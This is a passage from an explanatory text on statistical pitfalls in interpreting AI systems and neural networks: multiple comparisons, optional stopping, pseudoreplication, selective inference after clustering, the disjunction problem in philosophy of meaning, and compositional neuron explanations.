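An interpreter can also search through outputs. Suppose an image generator ignores its prompt and draws one of ten equally likely subjects at random. Someone enters a gibberish string, gets four images, and calls the string consistent if at least three of them share a subject. For any one subject, the chance of exactly three images is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036, and the chance of four is 0.0001. Adding these and multiplying by ten subjects gives a 3.7% chance that the string will be called consistent.

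A 3.7% chance per string seems low enough to make a consistent string worth reporting. But if the person tries 50 strings, the chance of finding at least one consistent string is 1 − 0.963⁵⁰, or 85%. About 48 of the 50 strings would fail. Daras and Dimakis did not report how many strings failed for DALL-E 2.

The calculation also assumed that the subjects were equally common. If half of the generator's images show animals whatever the prompt, at least three of a string's four images will show an animal 31% of the time, so about 16 of the 50 strings would appear to mean "animal". The interpreter can produce the same effect by using broader descriptions, since more images fit "something outdoors" than "heron".

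### Stopping when the result looks good

An interpreter who fixes one category and one string in advance can still get a false match by choosing when to stop. Suppose the interpreter writes down that A means "animal", runs some trials, tests the result, and runs more trials if it is not yet significant. Each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and the interpreter stops only after getting one or giving up.

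The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate, citing 1969 work by Peter Armitage and colleagues. If a researcher tests at the 5% level at equally spaced points as data accumulate, the rate is 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Five looks produce fewer false positives than five independent tests, which would give 23%, because each look includes all the earlier data and so the results tend to agree. The rate still rises with every look, and a researcher who kept testing without limit would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

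Repeatedly testing a small sample as it grows is enough to produce false positives. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher began with ten observations in each of two groups, tested again after adding one observation to each group, and stopped at 50 if no effect had appeared. In 22% of the simulations, the researcher found an effect that did not exist. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having looked at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

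Stopping early is particularly tempting when the interpreter is also fitting the category. On average, the fitted category agrees with coin tosses 75% of the time with three trials per kind and 69% with five. An interpreter who would be satisfied with 70% therefore has, on average, enough agreement to stop after three trials per kind but not after five.

Looking at results early is harmless if the interpreter plans the looks and makes each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted looks would raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a significance level of 1.07% at each look would bring it back to 5%. Medical researchers rely on such corrections. The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, had five planned analyses with a lowered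 significance level at each. These corrections account only for repeated looks at one test, so an interpreter who also tries several categories has to correct for those as well.

### Running the same input many times

Suppose the coin-tossing system instead tosses the coin only once for each picture and returns the same symbol whenever that picture is shown again. An interpreter shows it three pictures of birds and three of other things, 100 times each. It returns A every time for the birds and B every time for the others. Treating these as 600 independent trials would give an extremely small p-value, even though the system tossed the coin only six times.

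The right permutation test shuffles the labels across pictures, not across runs. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose which three of the six pictures to call birds, and only one of them puts all three pictures that gave A in that group. So the one-sided p-value, which counts only matches between birds and A, is 1/20. Running each picture more times would leave it at 1/20, because there would still be only 20 ways to assign the labels. Adding pictures would lower the smallest possible p-value, to 1/70 with four birds and four other things and to 1/252 with five of each.

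Pseudoreplication is treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, he uses ten measurements from each of two rats to test whether the average for all rats is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. Averaging each rat's measurements first, which leaves two data points, gives a p-value of 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would add information about those rats but not about rats in general.

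This mistake is easy to make with language models, because generating another output takes almost no effort. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 people. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudoreplication as a common failure at the analysis stage and advises researchers to decide what counts as one independent observation before they begin. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows a similar rule in most of its analyses. It treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. In one set of tests, this reduced 195 prompts to 75 independent units.

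What counts as a unit depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes this point about mice. Repeated measurements of one mouse can mislead if the experiment is meant to tell us about a wider population. Similarly, running one heron picture 100 times is good evidence of what the system does with that picture, but it can mislead us about what the system does with other pictures.

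For the invented system that returned *vokt* and *serul* strings, shuffling the 120 pictures gave a p-value of about one in a million, which is strong evidence that the strings are related to what the pictures show. But "*vokt* means 'animal'" is a claim about animals in general, and the interpreter tried only three kinds of animal and three kinds of manufactured object. If pictures of the same kind tend to get similar strings, the independent units for this claim are the six kinds. The three animal kinds produced the most *vokt* strings, so the interpreter's division is the best of the 20 ways to choose three of the six kinds, and its p-value is 1/20. Adding twenty more pictures of herons would not lower that p-value, but adding a few new kinds of animal and object might.

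### Putting the search inside the permutation test

A permutation test can account for a search without counting overlapping categories. The interpreter has to repeat the entire search on each shuffled data set, not just recalculate the score of the category that scored best on the original data.

1. Write down every step that leads from the trials to the reported match, including how to cluster the outputs, which categories to consider, how to score them and how to choose the best.
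2. Carry out these steps on the real data and record the best score.
3. Shuffle the outputs among the inputs. If repeated runs of one input resemble each other, keep them together and shuffle whole inputs.
4. Carry out all the steps again on the shuffled data, choosing whichever category fits best this time, and record its score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Count the shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / 1,000.

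For the original coin-tossing system with one trial per kind, every shuffle also produces a category with a perfect score, so k is 999 and the p-value is 1, as it should be. With 25 trials per kind, the best scores in the shuffled data average about 58%, and the real score must reach about 61% to be significant at the 5% level. An interpreter who fixed the winning category before shuffling the data would put the cut-off at about 55%, and so would report a match for about nine out of ten coin-tossing systems.

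*Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) applies the same idea to choosing among statistical models by comparing the best model on the real data with the best model in each shuffle. Unlike the usual test, it does not allow any outcome to keep its original place. The usual test allows every ordering because its guarantee depends on the real ordering being one of many equally likely ones.

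*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) used simulated data with no real effect to measure how often a shuffle test finds a false one when it leaves out the search for the best analysis. Choosing the best of four candidate analyses and shuffling the data only for that one produced a false effect 10% of the time. With eight candidates, the rate was 24%. Repeating the choice in every shuffle kept the rate at 3.3% with four candidates and 4.0% with eight. With a single candidate, the two tests were identical because there was nothing to choose.

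Repeating the search takes more computation, but researchers do it for analyses much more demanding than counting As and Bs. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) used brain scans to predict how severe patients' disease was. To test the predictions, the team shuffled the severity scores among the patients 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including tuning the models' settings.

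Keeping inputs together can limit what the test can show. Suppose the interpreter of the *vokt* strings had considered all ten ways of dividing the six kinds into two groups of three, and reported the best. Shuffling whole kinds would only change which kind had which strings. One of the ten divisions would always match the new arrangement as well as "animals" and "manufactured objects" matched the old one, so the p-value would be 1. With six kinds, the test can weakly support a division that the interpreter named in advance, but it can't support one chosen from all ten.

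The test also covers only the choices that the interpreter can repeat on shuffled data. A program can try the same 511 splits on every shuffle. A language model, which Heap and colleagues used to write explanations of features, could also write new ones for every shuffle. But a person who noticed that A went with things that go up cannot reliably say what they would have noticed in 999 shuffled tables. Shuffling also cannot recover strings that somebody discarded without recording them, or experiments that other people abandoned.

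Optional stopping also complicates tests that use shuffled data. If the interpreter stopped after 60 trials because the match looked good, they should check each shuffled data set at the same points and apply the same stopping rule. In many of these data sets the match will not look good after 60 trials, so the rule would require a 61st trial, which does not exist. Unless the interpreter can simulate the missing trials, they must fix the number of trials, or the schedule of checks, before starting.

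## Whether output clusters exist before the algorithm draws them

The coin-tossing system returned only A or B, so its interpreter never had to decide which outputs to treat as the same. For the *vokt* and *serul* strings, a clustering algorithm made that decision. The system may produce two distinct kinds of string, or its strings may form a continuous range that the algorithm cut in two. Chen and Gao (2023) note in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* that clustering algorithms return distinct groups even when all the data come from a single population.

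### How two common algorithms form clusters

K-means needs outputs in the form of numbers, and the interpreter has to choose the number of clusters, K. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe a standard version, Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick K of the outputs at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every output to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the outputs assigned to it.
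4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no output changes cluster.

The result can depend on the starting centres, and the algorithm doesn't check for a gap between the clusters. The numbers 1 to 6 are evenly spaced, but with 1 and 6 as starting centres the algorithm puts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 4, 5 and 6 in the other.

Hierarchical clustering needs only a measure of how much any two outputs differ, so it can work directly on strings. It starts with every output in its own cluster, merges the two most similar clusters, and repeats this until it reaches the number of clusters the interpreter asked for. The interpreter also chooses a linkage, the rule for measuring how much two clusters differ. Average linkage uses the average difference between members of the two clusters, and single linkage uses the smallest.

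Suppose an invented system ignores its pictures and returns a random number from a bell curve. After 100 trials, the interpreter runs k-means with two clusters, and the algorithm cuts the numbers near the middle, with about 50 on each side. Measured in standard deviations of the whole curve, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the two means are 1.6 apart. Within each half, the standard deviation is about 0.6. A t-test divides the difference between the means by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

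t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

With groups of this size, a t value above about 2 usually counts as significant. But the t-test assumes somebody chose the groups without looking at the numbers. Here the algorithm put the high numbers in one group and the low numbers in the other, so a large difference was certain. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, ran a similar simulation 2,000 times. Each time, they drew 200 values from one bell curve and grouped them with hierarchical clustering. The t-test's p-values were far too small.

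### Using the same data twice

Double dipping is the mistake of using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. An interpreter does this by clustering the numbers, hypothesizing from the clusters that two groups differ, and then testing that hypothesis on the same numbers.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2022), Gao, Bien and Witten simulated 2,000 data sets that had no groups to find. Each data set had 100 observations, and each observation was a pair of random numbers from the same bell curve. For each data set, they used average linkage to form three clusters, picked two of them at random, and applied a standard test for a difference in means. A valid test would have produced p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05. The standard test rejected the true null hypothesis of no difference in means far too often.

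Gao and colleagues took 600 human blood cells that biologists had already identified as a single type, memory T cells, and clustered them by the activity of 500 genes. The algorithm returned three clusters, of 64, 428 and 108 cells. The standard test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, although the researchers knew of no real groups among the cells.

Double dipping also misleads people about how real groups differ. Chen and Gao simulated observations with ten correlated features and two true groups that differed in only two of them. They ran k-means and then tested features that did not differ between the groups. Over 1,500 data sets, the p-values were much too small. So even if *vokt* and *serul* strings are two kinds, an interpreter who measures ten properties of each string and tests them one by one may wrongly conclude that the kinds also differ in, say, their number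 of vowels.

### Why splitting the sample does not help

Clustering half of the observations and testing the other half does not prevent false positives. Gao and colleagues tried this on data with no groups. They clustered the first half, then gave each observation in the second half the label most common among its three nearest neighbours in the first. They ran the standard test on the second half only, and it still rejected the null hypothesis far too often. Chen and Witten found the same with k-means.

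In the bell-curve system, for example, if the first 50 numbers put the cut near zero, the interpreter assigns each of the other 50 to a cluster by which side of zero it falls on. The second 50 played no part in placing the cut, but their values still determine their groups, so the two means are again about 1.6 standard deviations apart and the t-statistic is about 9.

Splitting each observation instead of the sample can work. Suppose the random variation in a number x follows a bell curve with a known variance. The interpreter draws a random number w from a bell curve with the same variance and makes two copies, x + w and x − w, which are independent of each other. The interpreter can then cluster the first copies and use the resulting labels to test for differences between the clusters in the second copies. Both copies are noisier than the original, so the test is more likely to miss a real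 difference.

### Taking the algorithm's choice into account

Selective inference is a set of methods for testing a hypothesis that the data helped to choose. Gao and colleagues' version changes the question behind the p-value. The standard test asks how often two groups would be this far apart if their true means were equal. The new one considers only data sets from which the algorithm would return these same two clusters, and asks how often the cluster means would be at least this far apart:

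p = P(D ≥ d | the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2)

Here d is the observed distance between the two cluster means, and D is the distance in a random data set where the true means are equal. The bar means "given that".

This probability depends on unknown details of the true means, so Gao and colleagues hold everything in the data fixed except the distance between the two clusters. In effect, they slide the clusters together or apart along the line joining their means and check whether the algorithm still returns them. If S is the set of distances at which it does, the p-value becomes:

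p = P(φ ≥ d and φ is in S) / P(φ is in S)

The random distance φ equals σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × χ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes, and χ is the length of a vector of independent standard normal values, one for each feature.

In the bell-curve example, σ is 1 and each cluster has 50 members, so φ is the absolute value of a bell-curve number with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose the means are 1.60 apart and the algorithm returns the same clusters only if they are at least 1.57 apart. The means can hardly move closer without changing the clusters, because some numbers lie just on either side of the cut. The chance that φ is at least 1.60 is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is the p-value the standard test would give with σ known. The chance that φ is at least 1.57 is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing the first by the second gives a p-value of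 about 0.30, so the clusters are no further apart than the algorithm would make them anyway. If a real gap had allowed the means to come within 1.00 of each other without changing the clusters, the p-value would have been about two in a billion.

Gao and colleagues applied both tests to the 600 memory T cells and to a mixture of 200 cells from each of three types.

| Cells | Clusters returned | Standard p-values | Conditional p-values |
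|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 64, 428 and 108 cells | All below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 |
| Three types | Almost exactly the three types | All below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | All below 10⁻²⁷ |

The conditional test can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For three pairs of clusters containing different species, the test found no significant difference at the 5% level, although the clusters looked far apart on a plot. In each pair, the distance between the clusters was close to the minimum at which the algorithm would still have returned the same clusters. A large p-value from this test is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is an artefact.

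K-means is harder to handle because many different sequences of assignments can end in the same clusters. Chen and Witten solved this by considering only data sets in which every assignment in every round is the same as in the real data. Their test has the right false-positive rate, but the extra restriction makes it more likely to miss a real difference.

### When the natural variation is unknown

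Both tests require knowing the covariance of the features, meaning how much each one varies and how they vary together. Someone interpreting an opaque system rarely knows this. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) shows that estimating it from the clustered data means accepting either false positives or missed differences.

One estimate uses the variation within each cluster. It is too small when k-means has split a single group, because k-means chooses clusters to minimise that variation. The other estimate uses the variation in the whole sample. It is too large when there are real groups, because it includes the distances between them. The table shows results for k-means at the 5% significance level. The last column is for one particular distance between two true groups.

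| Test | False positives with a single group | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Witten's, with variation within clusters | 16.1% | |
| Chen and Witten's, with variation in the whole sample | Within the limit | 18% |
| Chen and Witten's, with the true covariance | Within the limit | 78% |
| The 2026 test | 5.7% (of 900 data sets) | 99% |

The 2026 test avoids estimating the covariance. It repeatedly rearranges the observations in the two clusters without changing their overall mean or sample covariance, and keeps only the arrangements for which the algorithm returns the same clusters. The p-value is based on how many of these arrangements separate the clusters at least as well as the real data do. The test detected more real differences than Chen and Witten's test did when given the true covariance, because it puts fewer restrictions on the data sets it uses.

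The new test has its own limits. Its null hypothesis is stricter, requiring all the observations in the two clusters to have the same true mean, not just the averages to be equal. It also assumes the noise follows a bell curve. When Chen and Gao used data with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, the test still worked after k-means but gave too many false positives after average linkage.

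Chen and Gao's application to drug reviews resembles the problem of interpreting strings. They used a pretrained network to turn each review into a list of 384 numbers, which they reduced to twenty. First they took 75 reviews of birth control drugs, all with ratings of 4 or less out of 10. K-means split them into clusters of 41 and 34. A standard test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, while the new test gave 0.14. Then they took 100 reviews each of drugs for birth control, depression and acne. K-means returned three clusters, each more than 90% about one condition, and the new test gave p-values of 0.005 or less for every pair. Someone who could not read the reviews would have seen an impressive result from the standard test both times.

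Even a valid test for a difference in means does not show that there is a gap between the groups. In Gao and colleagues' model, every observation can have its own true mean. If the true means were spread evenly along a line, the two halves would have different averages without being separate groups. Hivert and colleagues say there is no generally accepted definition of a cluster. One of their tests checks whether a feature's values have more than one peak, which is closer to what an interpreter means by two kinds of string. A single bell curve still has only one peak after an algorithm divides it in two.

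### Two different hypotheses

An interpreter of the picture system might claim that *vokt* and *serul* strings differ, or that pictures of animals tend to produce *vokt* strings. The first claim is about outputs alone, and testing it on the clustered outputs requires methods like the ones above. The second is about inputs and outputs, and the interpreter can test it with an ordinary permutation test even if the clusters are arbitrary.

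Suppose the interpreter fixes the categories first, shows each picture once in random order, and clusters the outputs without using any information about the pictures. The null hypothesis is that the outputs have nothing to do with the categories. The proof that the test is valid takes four steps:

1. Take the list of outputs as given. The cluster of each output is then settled as well, because the algorithm used only the outputs.
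2. If the null hypothesis is true, the outputs give no information about the order in which the categories appeared, so every order is equally likely.
3. The real agreement score is therefore a random draw from the scores that all the possible orders would give with these clusters.
4. The chance that it is high enough to have a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for every possible list of outputs, so it also holds overall.

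No step requires the clusters to be real. The algorithm can also use random starting centres, as long as the random choices do not depend on the categories.

Suppose 50 of the bell-curve system's 100 pictures show animals and 50 show manufactured objects. The t-test comparing the two clusters of numbers gives a value of about 13. But since the numbers have nothing to do with the pictures, each cluster contains about 25 animals. If the interpreter reports a match only when at least 31 of the 50 animals fall in the same cluster, chance alone will produce a match just under 3% of the time.

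The second claim can also be true when the first is false. Suppose another system's numbers follow a bell curve for animals and another for objects, with the average for animals one standard deviation higher. The curves overlap so much that together they have a single peak, and a clustering algorithm can only cut through the middle. About 69% of the animals still fall above the cut and 69% of the objects below it, and a permutation test would normally detect the match. The link with animals is therefore real even though the clusters are artefacts. An interpreter who wrote a dictionary with one word for "animal" and one for "object" would misdescribe the system, because its output varies continuously.

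The p-value from shuffling the original 120 pictures does not depend on whether the *vokt* and *serul* clusters are real, but the claim that the system has two words needs separate evidence.

### What makes the simple test invalid

If the interpreter chooses the number of clusters by how well they match the categories, the clusters depend on the pictures and the first step of the proof fails. The same problem arises if the interpreter tries several algorithms or embeddings and keeps the one that matches best. As with a search over categories, the interpreter can correct for this by repeating the whole selection process in every shuffle.

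Clustering inputs and outputs together is worse. Suppose a system returns random numbers between 0 and 1, and the interpreter gives k-means each number together with a code for the input's category, 0 for animals and 10 for objects. With two clusters, k-means separates the codes and the agreement score is 100%. Nobody is likely to do this so openly, but an interpreter may do something similar by sorting strings by hand while looking at the pictures, or by using a network that reads each string together with its picture.

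The second step fails if trials depend on each other. If the interpreter runs each picture more than once, the solution is again to shuffle whole pictures rather than individual runs. A system with a memory may also produce mostly *vokt* strings for a while and mostly *serul* strings later. If the interpreter shows all the animals first, the strings will then match the categories only because of timing. Showing the pictures in random order prevents this.

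### Where the similarities come from

A clustering algorithm groups similar outputs, and the interpreter decides what counts as similar. The string *tkov* is *vokt* backwards. A measure that counts letters regardless of their order treats the two strings as identical. A measure that counts single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements puts them four changes apart, but puts *vokt* and *vokka* only two apart. The interpreter has no dictionary to show which measure suits the system.

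A poor measure of similarity can hide a real code. Suppose the system marks animals by ending a string in *t* and objects by ending it in *l*, and the other letters vary at random. A count of changed letters gives the last letter no more weight than the others, so the clusters will mostly reflect the random letters. A permutation test will probably find no match between the clusters and the two categories. The test is still valid, but its negative result is only weak evidence against the strings carrying information in some other form.

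Interpreters often use an embedding model, a network that turns each text or picture into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. What counts as similar depends on how the model was trained. A model trained on human writing might place "Apoploe", the first word of DALL-E 2's bird string, near the Latin names of birds because it shares pieces of words with them, whether or not DALL-E 2 uses that resemblance. In Chen and Gao's mixture of drug reviews, the clusters corresponded to medical conditions. An embedding designed to detect praise and complaint might have grouped the same reviews by rating, and both groupings would have described something real about the text.

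If another program acts on the outputs, the interpreter can rely less on human ideas of similarity and instead test whether replacing one output with another changes how that program behaves. Outputs that are interchangeable for the program belong together, however different they look. The interpreter still has to decide which differences in the program's behaviour matter.

The interpreter also chooses the number of clusters, and a good fit is a poor guide to whether that number is right. With the best possible cuts, two clusters account for 64% of the variance of a single bell curve, three account for 81%, and four for 88%. The figure keeps rising as clusters are added, until it reaches 100% when every output has its own. An interpreter who saw only the 81% might think the outputs fell mostly into three groups, when there was only one. A better check is to run the same algorithm on artificial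 data from a single group with the same overall spread, and see whether the real outputs fit noticeably better.

Some researchers start with many clusters and look for differences among them. Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, provide tests for several pairs at once. They point out that if researchers use the data to choose which pairs to test, for instance by taking the two closest clusters, the test must also account for that choice. Testing each pair separately with a Bonferroni correction also controls false positives, but in their simulations this approach became stricter as the number of clusters rose from three to seven.

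Letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters does not remove the problem. Leiden community detection links each item to its nearest neighbours and groups items that have many links to each other. The user sets a resolution that affects how many groups it returns. Chen and Gao applied it at one resolution to mouse brain cells of a single subclass, and it split 60 cells into two clusters and 180 into three. Their test found no significant difference between the clusters in either case.

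### What stability can show

A common way to check a clustering is to repeat it with different random seeds, algorithms or samples of the outputs. Two clusterings agree on a pair of outputs if both put them together or both put them apart, and the share of pairs on which they agree is a measure of stability. If that share is little better than chance, the interpreter should not build a dictionary on either clustering.

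High stability is weaker evidence of real clusters than it seems, because an algorithm can make the same arbitrary cut every time. With two clusters, k-means cuts a single bell curve near its middle. By a rough calculation, the cuts from two separate samples of 100 numbers would agree on which side to put about nine in ten numbers. With two features, if the outputs form a round cloud with no groups, the direction of the cut will vary from sample to sample. If that cloud is long and thin instead, k-means will cut it across the middle each time, because the outputs vary more in one direction than in another.

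Agreement between algorithms is only partly independent evidence that clusters exist. If k-means and hierarchical clustering use the same embedding and distance measure, they may agree because of those shared choices. Changing the embedding as well is a stricter test, although two embedding models trained on similar text may still share many associations.

Unstable clustering does not prove that the groups are unreal. Chen and Gao simulated three true groups arranged in a row and ran k-means from various starting centres. Some starting centres led the algorithm to merge the middle group with one of the outer ones. As a result, k-means became slightly worse at finding the true groups once they were very far apart, even though they were then easier to tell apart.

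Even separate and stable clusters may have nothing to do with the inputs. Suppose the picture system runs on two servers with different software versions, and each picture goes to one at random. One version writes strings like *vokt* and the other strings like *serul*. The two clusters would appear with almost any seed, algorithm or sensible measure of distance, and a valid test would confirm that they differ. Yet about half of the animal pictures and about half of the pictures of manufactured objects would produce *vokt* strings.

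## Whether a category assembled afterwards can be a meaning

An interpreter may rule out chance, confirm that the output clusters are real, and still not know what the strings mean. Suppose a system returns a certain string for most pictures of birds and some pictures of insects. The system is wrong about the insects if the string means "bird", but has made no mistakes if it means "bird or insect". Daras and Dimakis faced the same choice when flying insects appeared, and widened "birds" to "something that flies".

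### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such meanings the disjunction problem, and it began as an objection to causal theories of content. These theories start from the idea that a mental symbol is about dogs because dogs cause it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes, including foxes seen in poor light, a dose of LSD, and the question of what kind of animal is named Fido. If dogs and foxes both cause the symbol, a causal theory needs a reason to say that it means "dog" and that the foxes cause mistakes. Otherwise the symbol could equally mean "dog or fox". The encyclopedia entry traces the problem to Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*.

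Dennis Stampe gave an early answer in 1977, proposing that a symbol's meaning depends only on what causes it in normal conditions. The number of rings in a tree shows its age if the weather has been normal, and a symbol might likewise mean whatever causes it in good light and at a sensible distance. This excludes most foxes mistaken for dogs. However, the dog's image on the retina also causes the symbol in good light, and the theory doesn't yet explain why the symbol is about the dog and not the image. The symbol might also mean "dog in good light" rather than "dog". An interpreter who tests a picture system only on sharp photographs has the same difficulty, since a string that seems to mean "bird" might mean "bird in a sharp photograph".

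### Answers from philosophy and what they require

Fodor's own answer, published in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined in 1990, was asymmetric dependence. Suppose insects cause the string only because birds do. If birds stopped causing it, insects would stop too, but if insects stopped, birds would still cause it. The link with insects then depends on the link with birds and not the other way round, so the string means "bird". Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, explains that this is meant to account for robustness, the fact that a symbol can mean "cow" even though other things sometimes cause it.

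To apply asymmetric dependence to an AI system, an interpreter would need to know whether each link survives when the other is broken. They could alter one copy of the network until birds no longer produce the string, and another until insects no longer do. If both links break in both copies, both probably depend on something that birds and insects share, such as wings. If each link survives without the other, neither depends on the other, and asymmetric dependence gives no reason to prefer "bird".

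The experiment can be run on a network, though not on a person, but the results are hard to interpret. Retraining a network to break one link usually changes others, so we may learn little about the original from the altered copy. The dependence also has to exist in the system under study. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects that it is not enough to consider hypothetical cases in which Fodor's conditions hold, and that one must ask whether the relevant laws depend on each other in this way in actual cases.

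Another answer, held by Ruth Millikan and others, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). On the classical versions of this view, the function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp, has no evolutionary history, so on those versions his states represent nothing. An AI system has not evolved either. But Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design, and thinks that even Swampman would acquire them once he started learning from feedback.

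The interpreter would then need to know what training rewarded and which later parts of the system use the string. When a second network receives the string, the insects are mistakes if training rewarded that network only for finding birds, but not if it was rewarded for finding any flying animal. If every flying animal in the training pictures was a bird, both functions would have earned the same rewards, and the training history would not settle which function the string has. Rewards usually depend only on a network's final output, so the function of a neuron in the middle depends on what the later layers do with its activity.

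In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued that content depends partly on what a thinker does and partly on whether a property is natural enough to be an eligible content. He called properties natural if they mark real similarities. One example is "quadding", which is the same as adding for small numbers but gives 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. The sums a person has done so far may fit both, but Lewis considered quadding less natural, "worse by a disjunction". He accepted that somebody could still intend to quadd.

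Lewis needed such a constraint because fit alone leaves too many interpretations. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* illustrates this by taking a sensible interpretation of a language and rearranging what its words refer to so that every sentence keeps the same truth conditions. The result looks crazy but fits just as well. On this reading, a theory of meaning is more eligible when its definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties are shorter, and one trades eligibility off against fit. Others read him differently, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* offers four arguments against the orthodox interpretation.

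An interpreter of the picture system who followed Lewis would need to know which properties are natural and how much fit to give up for them. "Animals" scored 72.5% and "animals or teapots" scored 75.8%, but the idea of naturalness doesn't determine whether a gain of 3.3 percentage points justifies adding teapots to the category. Lewis also assumed that a thinker has beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone who has lived the thinker's life. The nearest thing an AI system has to a life is its training. A system trained on pictures of garden ornaments might treat herons and teapots as similar for reasons its interpreter doesn't know about.

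According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory has won general agreement. Attempts to pick out the right causes repeatedly risk relying on the notion of meaning they are supposed to explain.

### A program that builds disjunctions

Researchers who interpret neural networks build disjunctions deliberately, whereas philosophers usually discuss ones invented to challenge a theory. In network dissection, a program compares where a neuron is active in a set of pictures with where people have labelled "water", "bed" and so on, and gives the neuron the best-matching label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended this method by letting the program join labels with AND, OR and NOT.

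They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes, using pictures with 1,105 labelled concepts. The program works as follows:

1. Mark the positions in the pictures at which the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. These positions form the neuron's mask.
2. Score each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the number of positions in both the mask and the concept divided by the number in either.
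3. Keep the ten best, join each to further concepts with AND, OR or NOT, score the new formulas, and again keep the ten best. This procedure is a beam search.
4. Stop at a maximum length and report the formula with the highest IoU.

With M for the mask and C for the positions that a concept or formula covers, the score is:

IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

An agreement score would not work here because the mask covers so few positions. A description that never applied would match the neuron at 99.5% of positions, even though its IoU would be 0.

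Longer formulas scored better, with an average IoU of 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Network dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-term formula for that neuron includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. This looks like an improvement in meaning as well as in score, since bullrings and tennis courts look alike.

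### Why OR raises the score

However, the score can also rise when a new term has little to do with the neuron. Suppose a neuron's mask has 100 patches. A concept with 60 patches overlaps the mask in 30, so the union has 130 patches and the IoU is 30/130, or 0.231. A second concept has 100 patches, none of them in the first concept and only 20 of them in the mask, so it is a much worse match. Joining the two with OR still raises the score, because the overlap becomes 50 and the union 210, which gives an IoU of 0.238.

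The condition for this is easy to derive. Let I be the current overlap and U the current union. The new concept adds a patches inside the mask and b patches outside it, counting only patches that the formula does not already cover. The patches inside the mask are already part of the union, so the union grows only by b. The new score is higher if

(I + a) / (U + b) > I / U

Multiplying out and cancelling I × U from both sides leaves a × U > b × I, or

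a / b > I / U

So adding a term with OR raises the score whenever the term's overlap with the mask, divided by its area outside the mask, exceeds the current IoU. In the example, 20/80 is 0.25, which is above 0.231. Likewise, AND NOT raises the score when it removes a part of the formula for which this ratio is below the current IoU. A search that can use both therefore has many ways to raise the score.

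The test is easiest to pass when the existing description is poor. At the average IoU for single concepts, 0.059, a new concept needs only about 6% of its patches inside the mask to pass. An unrelated concept would typically fall short of that and lower the score, because the mask covers only 0.5% of all positions. But the program chooses from over a thousand concepts at every step, and a rare one may appear in only a few pictures. If the neuron happens to be active in one of those, the concept can pass by luck.

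When a neuron is active on a large share of the inputs, even an uninformative description can score well, because a formula that applies to every input has an IoU equal to that share. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They counted its neurons as active if their activation was above zero. One neuron's formula applied when the first sentence contained a noun and the second contained none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Its IoU was 0.586, the highest of the four examples they printed, yet they labelled the neuron "unclear". A neuron active on 59% of the sentence pairs would get about the same score from a formula that applied to every pair.

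### Labels that untrained networks also receive

Mu and Andreas looked only at each neuron's strongest activations in the picture network. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used k-means to divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best three-term formula for each.

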